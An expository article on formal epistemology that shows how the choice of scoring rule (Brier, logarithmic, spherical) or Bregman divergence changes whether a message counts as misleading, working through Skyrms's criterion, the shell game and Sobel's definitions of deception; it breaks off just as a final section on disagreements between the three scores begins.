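# How the choice of scoring rule or divergence changes which messages count as misleading

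## What it means for a message to move beliefs away from the truth

In formal epistemology and the theory of signalling, a misleading message is one that moves its receiver's degrees of belief further from the truth. The message can be true, the sender need not intend the effect, and the receiver need not end up with an outright false belief. The definition requires a measure of distance from the truth, and philosophers and statisticians use several, including the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. Some messages move the receiver closer to the truth by one score and further from it by another, so whether a message counts as misleading can depend on which score is used.

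A man selling a used car truthfully tells the buyer that it passed its inspection last month. But the inspection didn't cover the gearbox, which is failing. Before hearing this, the buyer's credence that the gearbox was failing was 0.5; now it is 0.2. Credences are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 over a set of exclusive and exhaustive states (here just "failing" and "sound").

To say that she moved the wrong way, one has to compare her credences with a benchmark. The obvious benchmark is certainty of the true state, which means credence 1 in "failing" and 0 in "sound". She began 0.5 short of that and ended 0.8 short, so the message misled her. Another possible benchmark is the credences of a better-informed speaker. For example, the seller may have heard a grinding noise and be 0.7 confident that the gearbox is failing. By this benchmark, his message misled her if it moved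 her credences away from his, whether or not the gearbox is failing.

With two possible states, once the truth is known, it is clear whether a message moves beliefs away from it, because any credence the true state loses goes to the false one. With three states this can be unclear, because a message can raise the credence in the truth and in one of the falsehoods at the same time.

### Skyrms's criterion and the shell game

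The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential test in his book *Signals* (2010), under which a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He worked with sender-receiver games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. In these games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act, and the payoffs to both depend on the state and the act. Skyrms wanted the theory to cover bacteria as well as people, so he used the probabilities of states given a signal and did not refer to the receiver's mental states. He defined deception as misleading information that a sender sends systematically and that benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

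The criterion can be stated compactly using Skyrms's own measure of content, which Martínez sets out in *Deception as Cooperation*. The information in a signal M in favour of a state S is log₂ Pr(S | M) − log₂ Pr(S), and the signal's content is the list of these numbers, one for each state. A signal misleads if the true state's number is negative or any false state's number is positive. Because probabilities sum to 1, the true state's probability cannot fall unless some false state's rises, so the first condition is redundant. A signal therefore misleads if and only if it raises the probability of at least one false state.

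Counting a message as misleading whenever it raises the probability of any false state is very strict. Under this rule, a shift in beliefs and its exact reversal can both be misleading, as the philosophers Fallis and Lewis showed in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019). Suppose the first of three states is true, and some evidence shifts the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This evidence misleads because the second state is false and its probability rises. If further evidence then shifts the probabilities back, that evidence misleads too, because the third state is false and its probability rises.

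The problem is worse if the second piece of evidence, instead of reversing the first shift, turns (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) into (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This step also misleads, since the third state, which is false, rises from 1/5 to 1/4. Yet together the two steps raise the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower each false state from 1/3 to 1/4, which is not misleading under the criterion. Fallis and Lewis grant that this is not a contradiction, and that two pieces of evidence can each mislead alone and still help together. But ordinarily when that happens, the later piece does not mislead someone who already has the earlier one, and here it does.

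Their main counterexample is a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so your credences go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose the ball is under the first cup. Your credence that it is under the second, a false state, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so on Skyrms's criterion you have been misled. But you have learned only that the ball isn't under the third cup, and your credences in the other two have risen in the same proportion. An elimination message is a true message, like this one, that rules out one false state and leaves the ratios among the remaining credences unchanged. Because the ruled-out state's credence is redistributed among the remaining states, any other false state that still has some credence gains more, and the message counts as misleading on Skyrms's criterion.

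Skyrms had used signals of this type to argue that universal deception can be stable, against Kant's view that it is impossible. In his game, three states are equally likely. The sender sends one signal in either of the first two states and another in the third. After the shared signal, the receiver picks a compromise act with a payoff of 8 for the receiver and 10 for the sender. If the receiver knew the exact state, the best act would have a payoff of 10 for the receiver and 2 for the sender. So the sender gains by being vague, and the receiver loses. The receiver's probabilities, though, shift exactly as they do in the shell game. In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith (2012) had already objected that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth," since the sender here only says something weaker than she knows.

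Fallis and Lewis propose to fix this by counting a signal as misleading if and only if it makes the probabilities less accurate. As one would want, the shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) then counts as an improvement and its reversal as misleading. The empty cup does not count as misleading.

Fallis and Lewis don't say which measure of accuracy is right. Some epistemologists defend the logarithmic rule and many others the Brier rule, but Fallis and Lewis argue that the choice doesn't affect their paper's conclusions, because their examples come out the same on every measure in the literature. That is true of those examples but not of elimination messages in general. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson 2024) describes starting credences from which an elimination raises the Brier score. The repaired definition therefore doesn't determine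 whether such messages are misleading until someone specifies a measure.

The repair also has a problem that remains whichever standard measure is used. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Most people would call that deception. But once the mimicry reaches equilibrium, the male can infer from the signal only that either a mate or a predator is nearby, and the signal doesn't change how probable one is relative to the other. Fallis and Lewis accept the consequence that the signal does not mislead him. Two years later, their paper *Animal deception and the content of signals* offered a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead.

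Whether a signal counts as misleading can depend on how the states are divided. Suppose the male's credences are 0.2 for a mate, 0.1 for a predator and 0.7 for neither, and the signal changes them to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If a predator sent it, his credence in the true state has more than tripled, and the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores all improve. But if the same situation is described with only two states, "mate" and "no mate", his credence in the true state, "no mate", has dropped from 0.8 to 1/3, and every reasonable measure counts the signal as misleading. An editors' note at PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists both the accuracy measure and the partition into states among the factors that determine whether a signal counts as misinformation. Comparisons between measures therefore only make sense with the partition held fixed.

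### Three ways to score a belief

A scoring rule is a function that gives the inaccuracy of a set of credences once the true state is known. Conventions differ on the sign; throughout what follows, a higher score is worse and a perfect score is 0. Write q₁, q₂, … for the receiver's credences and t for the true state. The three standard rules are:

- Brier score: (1 − qₜ)² plus the sum of qⱼ² over all the false states j
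- Logarithmic score: −ln qₜ
- Spherical score: 1 − qₜ / √(q₁² + q₂² + …)

The Brier score is the squared straight-line distance between the credences and the truth, where the truth is written as a list with a 1 for the true state and 0 elsewhere. The logarithmic score depends only on the credence in the true state. Skyrms measures the amount of information in a signal by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the divergence from certainty of the truth to the receiver's credences equals the logarithmic score. Godfrey-Smith suggests using the divergence in this way, with logarithms to base 2, so a signal whose content is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) when the second state is true lies one bit from the truth, or 0.693 nats with the natural logarithm. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* also uses the logarithm of the true state's probability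 to define deceptive signals. The spherical score is found by dividing the credence in the truth by the length of the credence vector and subtracting the result from 1. It depends only on the vector's direction, and is 0 when the vector points straight at the true state and 1 when it lies at right angles to it.

For the credences (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), with the first state true, the sums are quick. The Brier score is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.56. The logarithmic score is −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The length of the vector is √0.36 = 0.6, so the spherical score is 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 0.333. The same arithmetic for each belief state in the examples above gives:

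| Credences, first state true | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.423 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 0.560 | 0.916 | 0.333 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.375 | 0.693 | 0.184 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.293 |

The misleadingness of a message is then the receiver's inaccuracy after the message minus their inaccuracy before it. A message misleads if this difference is positive and informs if it is negative. For the empty cup, the difference is −0.167 on the Brier score, −0.405 on the logarithmic score and −0.130 on the spherical score. Lewis and colleagues work through the same Brier figures, with inaccuracy falling from 2/3 to 1/2, for an imagined scientist of the early 1600s who held three hypotheses about the liver equally likely until William Harvey's experiments ruled out the idea that it continuously produces blood. For the car seller's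 remark, with the gearbox in fact failing, the differences are +0.78, +0.916 and +0.465 on the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores.

These numbers have the same sign, but their sizes can be compared only within one score. The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, the spherical from 0 to 1, and the logarithmic has no upper limit, so +0.916 on one score should not be read as worse than +0.465 on another. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) scores each proposition separately against its own negation and averages the results. For the logarithmic and spherical rules with three or more states, this method gives numbers that can't be converted into those in the table by simple rescaling.

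Every measure must satisfy a condition that Joyce calls truth-directedness, which requires inaccuracy to fall whenever some credences move closer to their truth values and none moves away. Every measure that meets this condition therefore counts a message as informative if it raises the probability of the true state and of no false state, and as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state and of no false state. In the remaining cases, the probability of at least one false state rises while some other credence becomes more accurate, and the verdict depends on how the measure weighs these changes against each other. Skyrms's criterion in effect counts all of these messages as misleading.

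### When the speaker is unsure

So far the benchmark has been certainty, which suits a judge who knows how things turned out. Speakers often don't know. To judge a message by the speaker's own lights, work out its misleadingness separately for each state the speaker thinks possible, then average the results, weighting each by the speaker's credence in that state. With benchmark p and a score S, the formula is

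Σᵢ pᵢ × [S(credences after, i) − S(credences before, i)].

The seller is 0.7 confident that the gearbox is failing. Under the logarithmic score, his remark raises the buyer's loss by 0.916 nats if the gearbox is failing and lowers it by 0.470 if it is sound. Weighted by his own probabilities, the average change is 0.7 × 0.916 − 0.3 × 0.470, or about +0.50 nats, so by his own beliefs he has misled her. If p puts all its weight on one state, the sum has a single term and this definition reduces to the earlier one.

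A message can be misleading by one benchmark and not by the other. Suppose the grinding noise came from a loose heat shield and the gearbox is sound. Measured against the truth, the remark scores −0.470, because it moved the buyer's beliefs closer to the truth. Measured against the seller's credences, it still scores +0.50, because he moved her away from what he had reason to think. Measuring what a message did to its audience requires the truth as the benchmark. The speaker's credences seem better for judging honesty, though they are harder to find out.

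Subtracting the expected score of the speaker's own credences from each expected score gives the regret, which is the extra inaccuracy the speaker expects because the receiver holds her own credences instead of his. In the example, regret rises from 0.08 to 0.58 nats. The increase is still 0.50 nats because the subtracted term cancels.

### Strict propriety

The absolute gap between credence and truth value, perhaps the most natural measure of inaccuracy, can favor exaggeration when averaged over a speaker's credences. Suppose the speaker is 0.7 confident of a proposition, and the receiver is scored on that proposition alone. If the receiver also holds 0.7, the gap is 0.3 when the proposition is true and 0.7 when it is false, so the speaker expects a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the receiver is certain that the proposition is true, the gap is 0 or 1, and the speaker expects 0.7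 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. A speaker who raises the receiver's credence from 0.7 to certainty therefore gets a misleadingness of 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, which counts as an improvement even though the receiver no longer shares the speaker's credence and is now overconfident by the speaker's own estimate.

Squaring the gap fixes this. The expected squared gap is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for the receiver at 0.7 and 0.30 for the receiver who is certain, so the same exaggeration now scores +0.09. (The Brier score sums over both the proposition and its negation, which doubles all of these figures but changes no comparison.) For a receiver at credence c, the expected absolute gap is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.4c, which keeps falling until c reaches 1, whereas the expected squared gap is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7.

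A score is strictly proper if its expected value, computed from any credences, is lowest for those credences and no others. The logarithmic and spherical scores are also strictly proper. A speaker with credence 0.7 in a proposition expects a logarithmic score of 0.61 for that credence and an infinite score for certainty, because of the 0.3 chance that the proposition is false. The expected spherical score is 0.24 for a credence of 0.7 and 0.30 for certainty.

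The absolute measure's fault appears only when the benchmark is uncertain. When the benchmark is certainty and credences sum to 1, the total absolute gap equals 2(1 − qₜ), twice the shortfall in the true state, so a message moves beliefs away from the truth on this measure exactly when it does on the logarithmic score. This agreement may be part of why the measure has had serious defenders; Joyce names Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich.

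Joyce objects to the absolute measure because it can make a person's own beliefs lead her to expect other beliefs to be more accurate, and nobody can sensibly rely on beliefs like that. He imagines someone who thinks a die is fair and so gives credence 5/6 to each of the six propositions of the form "face 1 will not come up". On the absolute measure, she must expect to do better by being certain of all six, though one of them has to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a starker example. Whichever of three exclusive and exhaustive states is true, credence 1/3 in each gets an absolute inaccuracy score of 4/3, while credence 0 in each, which is incoherent, gets a better score of 1.

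The same trouble arises with other powers of the gap between belief and truth. Joyce works out the effect of raising the gap to any power, and only a power of 2 gives a strictly proper score. By his formula, a speaker at 0.7 would see the receiver as best off at about 0.84 if the power were 1.5, and at about 0.60 if it were 3. Powers between 1 and 2 therefore favour exaggeration, and powers above 2 favour hedging.

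Many different scores are still strictly proper. Joyce gives a recipe, based on a theorem of Mark Schervish, for building a strictly proper score from almost any penalty for the case where the proposition is true. Even the cubed gap can be used this way, by keeping (1 − c)³ for a true proposition and replacing c³ with (3c² − 2c³)/2 for a false one. The speaker at 0.7 then once again expects a receiver at 0.7 to do best.

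## The theorem that ties strictly proper scores to divergences and to decisions

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, but each is built in the same way from its own strictly convex function, meaning a function whose graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points. This function determines both the score and the regret.

John McCarthy stated the result for finitely many states in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, though he called his version "figurative". According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to distributions on the real line in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterization in 2007. Their 2005 report, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, has a proof of only a few lines, and the argument is even simpler with finitely many states.

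### From a score to a convex function and back

Write S(q, i) for the inaccuracy of credences q when state i is true, and eᵢ for certainty of state i. Assume that S is finite, except perhaps when the true state had credence 0. The theorem has two parts:

- S is strictly proper if and only if there is a strictly convex function G such that S(q, i) is minus the height, above the point eᵢ, of the plane that touches G at q. (One can add a constant for each state, which changes no comparison. Setting perfect scores to 0 removes it.)
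- The regret of holding q when the benchmark is p is the gap at p between G and that plane: D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − ∇G(q)·(p − q), where ∇G(q) is the list of G's slopes at q.

The expression for D(p, q) is the Bregman divergence of G.

To prove this, start with a strictly proper S. Someone with credences p expects the credences q to have inaccuracy Σ pᵢ S(q, i). Call minus this quantity L_q(p). For a fixed q it is linear in p, so its graph is a flat plane. Let G(p) be L_p(p), which is minus the inaccuracy that someone with credences p expects of her own credences. Strict propriety means that L_q(p) is less than G(p) unless q = p, so each plane L_q touches G at q and lies below it everywhere else. It follows that G is strictly convex. Take two different credence vectors a and b and any mixture r = λa + (1 − λ)b, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. Then

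G(r) = L_r(r) = λL_r(a) + (1 − λ)L_r(b) < λG(a) + (1 − λ)G(b).

The gap G(p) − L_q(p) is the regret, which is the expected inaccuracy of q minus that of p, with both expectations taken under p.

For the converse, let G be strictly convex, and let S(q, i) be minus the height of the plane touching G at q, measured above the point that gives outcome i probability 1. The plane's height is linear in the probabilities, so the expected score under p is minus its height above p. The plane lies strictly below G except at q, so its height above p reaches G(p) only when q = p. The expected score is therefore lowest only at q = p, which makes S strictly proper. If G has a kink at q, several planes touch it there, and any of them works.

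For a yes-or-no question, G is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, draws the construction as a tangent line extended to both ends of the interval. For the Brier score, G(c) = 2c² − 2c. The car seller's remark left the buyer with credence 0.2 that the gearbox was failing. The tangent at 0.2 has slope −1.2 and reaches −1.28 at c = 1 and −0.08 at c = 0. These heights are the negatives of her Brier scores, which are 1.28 if the gearbox is failing and 0.08 if it is sound. The seller's own credence was 0.7. At c = 0.7 the curve is at −0.42 and the tangent is at −0.92, so the regret is the gap between them, 0.50.

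### The divergences of the three scores

For a given score, G is the negative of the expected inaccuracy of a set of credences, calculated using those same credences. We write |q| for the length of the credence vector q.

For the Brier score the expected inaccuracy is 1 − |q|², so G(q) = |q|² − 1 and the slopes are 2q. Then

D(p, q) = |p|² − |q|² − 2q·(p − q) = |p|² − 2p·q + |q|² = |p − q|²,

the squared straight-line distance between the benchmark and the receiver's credences.

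For the logarithmic score, G(q) = Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, which is minus the Shannon entropy, and the slope for state i is ln qᵢ + 1. The 1s cancel because both sets of credences sum to 1, which leaves

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the benchmark first and the receiver's credences second.

For the spherical score, G(q) = |q| − 1 and the slopes are q/|q|. Then

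D(p, q) = |p| − p·q/|q| = |p|(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With a fixed benchmark, then, the spherical regret depends only on the angle between the receiver's credences and the benchmark.

The seller's remark raises the buyer's regret, measured against his own credence, from 0.08 to 0.50 on the Brier score and from 0.05 to 0.30 on the spherical score, so he misled her by both scores, as he did by the logarithmic score. If the benchmark is instead certainty of the true state, the regret equals the score.

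Bregman divergences are not distances in the everyday sense, because they can violate the triangle inequality and usually change value when the two arguments are swapped. Savage showed that, for a yes-or-no question, a symmetric divergence can come from a proper score only if it is a linear function of (p − q)², the Brier score's divergence. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1985 result by Robert Nau, which implies that no proper score ranks probability densities in the same order as the total absolute gap, the largest absolute gap or the Hellinger distance (a distance between the square roots of the densities).

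### What a receiver can expect from messages

Convexity has a consequence that holds for every strictly proper score. Suppose the receiver knows how likely the sender is to send each message in each state, and updates by Bayes' rule. Her present credences are q. She expects message m with probability μₘ, and it would take her to qₘ. The possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, average back to q. Before any message arrives she expects an inaccuracy of −G(q), and she expects that hearing one will reduce it by

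Σ μₘ G(qₘ) − G(q) = Σ μₘ D(qₘ, q).

The two sides are equal because the slope terms in the divergences cancel when the qₘ average to q. Neither side can be negative. *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences* (Chodrow, 2025) proves a converse, that if a divergence satisfies this equation for every collection of points and weights, it must be the Bregman divergence of G.

Suppose the car buyer gave a probability of 0.6 to hearing the seller's remark about the inspection, which lowers her probability that the gearbox is failing from 0.5 to 0.2. Without the remark, her probability would have risen to 0.95 (the expected value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.5, which matches her prior). The expected fall in her inaccuracy is then 0.27 on the Brier score, 0.31 nats on the logarithmic score and 0.17 on the spherical score. She can still be misled on a particular occasion, as she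 is when the gearbox is failing and he makes the remark anyway. But if she understands the seller's habits, she can't expect to be misled on average, whichever strictly proper score she uses.

### Regret as an average over decisions

For yes-or-no questions, Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every strictly proper score measures the loss from bad decisions, averaged over a range of possible decisions. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) builds up to this result from a single choice, in which Alice decides whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her payoff is −1 in rain and −2 in dry weather. If she leaves it, her payoff is −4 in rain and 0 in dry weather. With credence x in rain, she expects x − 2 from taking the umbrella and −4x from leaving it, so she takes it when x is above her decision threshold of 2/5.

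How well she does depends only on whether her credence in rain is above 2/5 and whether it rains. Compared with the best choice for the actual weather, she loses 3 by leaving the umbrella behind on a wet day and 2 by carrying it on a dry day. Dividing by the total of 5, which Levinstein calls the stakes, gives losses of 3/5 and 2/5. More generally, a decision with threshold c has a loss of 1 − c for wrongly failing to act and c for wrongly acting, both multiplied by the stakes.

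If a benchmark p and a receiver's credence q are on the same side of c, the receiver does what the benchmark recommends and has no expected loss under p. If p is above c and q is below it, she fails to act, and her expected loss under p is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c per unit of stakes. In the opposite case, it is c − p. For example, if the forecast is 0.7 and Alice's credence is 0.2, her expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 1.5.

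Schervish's result, put in terms of regret, is that

D(p, q) = ∫ |p − c| G″(c) dc, taken over the thresholds c between p and q.

Here G″ is the second derivative of G. For a smooth G, this is Taylor's theorem with an integral remainder: G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q) equals the integral of (p − c)G″(c) from q to p. The factor |p − c| is the loss from a wrong decision at threshold c, and G″(c) is the score's weight on decisions at that threshold. Gneiting and Raftery print the weight as −G″, but the sign has to be positive when G is convex.

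| Score | Weight G″(c) | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Spherical | (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2) | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |

Multiplying a score by a constant multiplies all its weights by the same constant, so weights should be compared along each row. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score's weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1, and its total weight is infinite. The spherical score's weight is highest at 0.5, and thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75 account for 63% of its total, compared with 50% for the Brier score.

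In Levinstein's account, the weight combines how likely the receiver is to face a decision at that threshold with how much would be at stake. Each score therefore corresponds to a different mix of decisions. The Brier score fits someone who will be offered a bet paying $2 if a proposition is true, at a price drawn evenly from the range between $0 and $2. The logarithmic score roughly fits decisions about rare disasters. A homeowner with credence 0.01 that her house will burn down this year will pay much more for insurance than one with credence 0.0001. The fit is only rough because hardly anything she does will depend on whether her credence is one in a million or one in ten million. The spherical score suits choices that depend on whether something is more likely than not, such as whether to cancel a picnic. Levinstein concludes that the right score depends on the decisions a receiver expects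 to face.

A score that puts all its weight on one threshold is proper but not strictly proper. Alice's umbrella decision gives such a score, and credences of 0.5 and 0.9 get the same score under it. The zero-one score, which checks only whether the state the receiver thought most likely is the true one, puts all its weight at 0.5 when the question is yes-or-no. A score is strictly proper only if it puts some weight on every interval of thresholds.

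### When all strictly proper scores agree on a yes-or-no question

The integral makes it easy to work out when the choice of score doesn't matter. The derivations below use only the two theorems above.

Suppose a message moves the receiver from one credence to another on the same side of the benchmark. Every threshold between the benchmark and the nearer credence also lies between the benchmark and the further one. No weight is negative and every interval has some weight, so the nearer credence has lower regret on every strictly proper score. When the benchmark is certainty, no two credences can be on opposite sides of it, so with two states and a known truth, all strictly proper scores agree about every message.

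If the message moves the receiver past the benchmark, strictly proper scores can disagree about whether it misled her. Say the speaker's credence is 0.8, and his message moves the receiver from 0.62 to 0.95. Her old regret comes from thresholds between 0.62 and 0.8, and her new regret from thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95. These ranges don't overlap, so a score can put nearly all its weight on either one, and the message helps on some strictly proper scores and misleads on others.

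The standard scores already differ in this case. The squared distance on the one proposition falls from 0.0324 to 0.0225 (the full Brier regret is twice that), and the spherical regret falls from 0.038 to 0.015, but forward KL rises from 0.076 to 0.140. The logarithmic weight is about 4.2 at 0.62 and about 21 at 0.95, so the logarithmic score penalizes the overshoot much more heavily than the original shortfall.

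How far a speaker can exaggerate before her message counts as misleading therefore depends on the scoring rule. If the benchmark is 0.8 and the receiver starts at 0.62, the receiver's Brier regret falls as long as she ends up below 0.98. On the logarithmic score the limit is about 0.92. On the spherical score there is no limit, since even a receiver who ends up certain has less regret than she had at 0.62.

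### Three or more states

With three or more states, whether a message counts as misleading can depend on the choice of strictly proper score, even when the true state is known. Let t be the true state, and suppose a message moves the receiver from q₀ to q₁. The message counts as an improvement under every strictly proper score if and only if q₁ lies on the line segment between q₀ and certainty of t. It counts as misleading under every such score if and only if q₀ lies on the segment between q₁ and certainty of t. In every other case, it is an improvement under some strictly proper scores and misleading under others.

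Moving the receiver's credences in a straight line from q₀ towards certainty of t is enough to make the score fall at every step, for any strictly convex G. Along that line, G is a strictly convex curve that ends at certainty of t. The score is the gap at that endpoint between the curve and its tangent at the receiver's current credences. As the credences move towards the endpoint, the tangent's value there rises and the gap shrinks.

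To show that this condition is necessary, suppose q₁ is not on the line segment between q₀ and certainty of t. The segment is closed and convex, so some hyperplane separates it from q₁ (with three states, the hyperplane is a line across the triangle of possible credences). The hyperplane corresponds to a choice between two actions, the first with payoff aᵢ in each state i and the second with payoff 0 in every state. The receiver takes the first action when Σ aᵢqᵢ is positive. We can choose the payoffs so that this sum is positive at q₀ and at certainty of t but negative at q₁. A receiver with credences q₀ then takes the first action and gets aₜ, which is positive. After the message she takes the second action and gets 0, so the message lowers her payoff by aₜ.

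Her loss on this decision, compared with the best action for the true state, is a proper score, though not a strictly proper one. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score makes it strictly proper, because the sum of a proper score and a strictly proper score is strictly proper. The Brier score is never more than 2, so a small enough multiple can't outweigh aₜ, and the message is misleading on the combined score. This score jumps where the receiver switches actions, but we can round off the corresponding kink in G to make the score continuous without changing the result for q₀ and q₁.

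The proof also works when an uncertain benchmark p replaces certainty of t. All strictly proper scores then agree only if one of the two credence vectors lies on the line segment between the other and p. With two states, this condition reduces to the earlier rule about sides.

In the shell game, with the ball under the first cup, seeing that the third cup was empty moved your credences from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Someone now offers you, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is under the second cup. You should buy it if your credence in the second cup is above 0.4. You would have refused when your credence was 1/3, but now that it is 1/2 you buy the ticket, expecting to make 10 cents. You end up 40 cents worse off than if you hadn't looked under the third cup, even though what you learned was true and you updated on it correctly.

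The hyperplane here is the line on which the second cup has credence 0.4. Your old credences and the truth are on one side of it, and your new credences are on the other. In this case you can add the whole Brier score to the loss on the ticket, rather than a small multiple of it, and the resulting strictly proper score still rises from 0.667 to 0.900 when you see the empty cup.

A more natural score has the same effect. Suppose you care more about the second cup than about the others, so you multiply its term in the Brier score by w. The weighted score is still strictly proper, but if w is more than 2.2, it rises when you see the empty cup. Levinstein's reason for weighting propositions unequally is that people are far more likely to have to act on whether it will rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

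Both of these scores treat the cups differently. A score is symmetric if relabelling the states never changes it, and the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores are all symmetric. Under every symmetric strictly proper score, learning that the third cup is empty improves your accuracy. Write u for the starting credences and h for (1/2, 1/2, 0). Neither changes when the first two cups swap labels, so each scores the same whichever of those cups hides the ball. Someone with credences h therefore expects h to score S(h, 1) and u to score S(u, 1). By strict propriety she must expect h to do better, so S(h, 1) is less than S(u, 1). This is why Fallis and Lewis could say that the standard measures agree about their example. The argument requires equal starting credences and a symmetric score, and not everyone accepts that scores should be symmetric. Gneiting and Raftery note that the statistician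 Robert Winkler argued that symmetric scores don't always reward forecasting skill appropriately and called for asymmetric ones.

The straight-line condition is hard to meet because the message must shrink the credence in every false state by the same proportion. For a Bayesian receiver, the message must have been equally likely in all the false states to which she gave some credence, and more likely in the true one. A medical test with the same false-positive rate for every disease except the one it detects would qualify. An elimination message does not qualify unless it reduces the credence in every false state to zero, because otherwise it does so for one false state and raises the credence in the others.

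Strictly proper scores can disagree even in the cases covered by Joyce's condition of truth-directedness, where some credences move toward the truth and none move away. Suppose the first state is true and a message moves the receiver from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). She has become more confident of the truth and less confident of one falsehood. Someone then offers her a bet that wins $10 in the second state, loses $10 in the third and loses $1 in the first. Before the message she valued this bet at −20 cents and would have refused it. Now she values it at +70 cents, accepts, and loses $1. A score built from this decision becomes strictly proper when some of the Brier score is added, and it counts the message as misleading. Strict propriety therefore does not guarantee truth-directedness. Joyce requires truth-directedness because a score without it could reward people for becoming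 less certain of truths and more certain of falsehoods.

Scores that add up a separate strictly proper yes-or-no score for each state do satisfy truth-directedness, whatever weights they give to the states. A message improves accuracy on all of these scores exactly when it moves no credence away from its truth value. If it raises the credence in a false state, a heavy enough weight on that state makes the total worse, so the message is misleading on at least one of these scores. A message that raises no such credence is misleading on none of them. So Skyrms's strict rule counts a message as misleading exactly when it makes the receiver less accurate on at least one weighting of the states.

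### Sobel's definition of deception

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019 manuscript, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), the economist Joel Sobel uses the same straight-line ordering in a definition of deception for sender-receiver games. He calls a message strongly deceptive if the sender could have sent another message that would have left the receiver with different beliefs on the line between her actual beliefs and certainty of the truth. By the result above, that other message would have made her more accurate on every strictly proper score. He notes that strongly deceptive messages are unusual when there are more than two states, because three sets of beliefs rarely fall on one line.

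Sobel's baseline differs from the one in the definition of a misleading message. He compares the receiver's beliefs with those another message would have produced, and he gives her starting beliefs no special role. The two comparisons coincide only if the alternative is silence and silence leaves her beliefs unchanged. Otherwise a message can bring the receiver closer to the truth and still be strongly deceptive. If the street performer could credibly show you where the ball is, then showing you an empty cup is strongly deceptive on Sobel's definition, because the line in that definition ends at certainty of the truth.

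Sobel also defines a weaker notion, which he calls simply "deceptive". A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a mixture of the beliefs another message would have produced and some beliefs that give the true state zero probability. Compared with the other message's beliefs, the true state has then lost at least as large a share of its probability as any other state. The weak and strong notions coincide with two states but can differ with three. Suppose the performer can only show you the empty third cup or do nothing. Doing nothing leaves you at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is a mixture of two parts (1/2, 1/2, 0) and one part certainty that the ball is under the third cup. Doing nothing is therefore weakly deceptive. It isn't strongly deceptive, and someone about to be offered the 40-cent ticket would have been better off with it than with seeing the empty cup.

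Deception in either sense can occur even when the receiver knows the sender's strategy and updates perfectly. In one of Sobel's examples, there are two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The sender always sends B in state 1 and sends either message in state 0. If the states are equally likely and the sender chooses A half the time in state 0, a receiver who hears B moves to credence 2/3 in state 1. Sending B in state 0 is strongly deceptive, because A would have revealed the true state. Yet the receiver gains accuracy on average, as any Bayesian receiver who knows the sender's strategy must if the messages are informative.

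In his later paper *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) aims in part to connect orderings of beliefs with the preferences of decision makers. The abstract for his 2024 talk at UC Irvine, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, describes a family of definitions of deception, each matched to a class of preferences. Behavior is deceptive under a given definition if and only if it harms a player with preferences in the matching class. The hyperplane proof gives a similar match for the straight-line ordering. One set of beliefs lies on the line between another and the truth exactly when no one choosing between two actions would do worse by holding the first set instead of the second.

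## Cases in which the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores disagree

Some of the scores used above to prove that strictly proper scores can disagree were constructed for that proof. The three standard scores are all symmetric, so they agree more often, but they can still disagree with ordinary numbers. In each change below, the first state is true and exactly one of the three scores rises.

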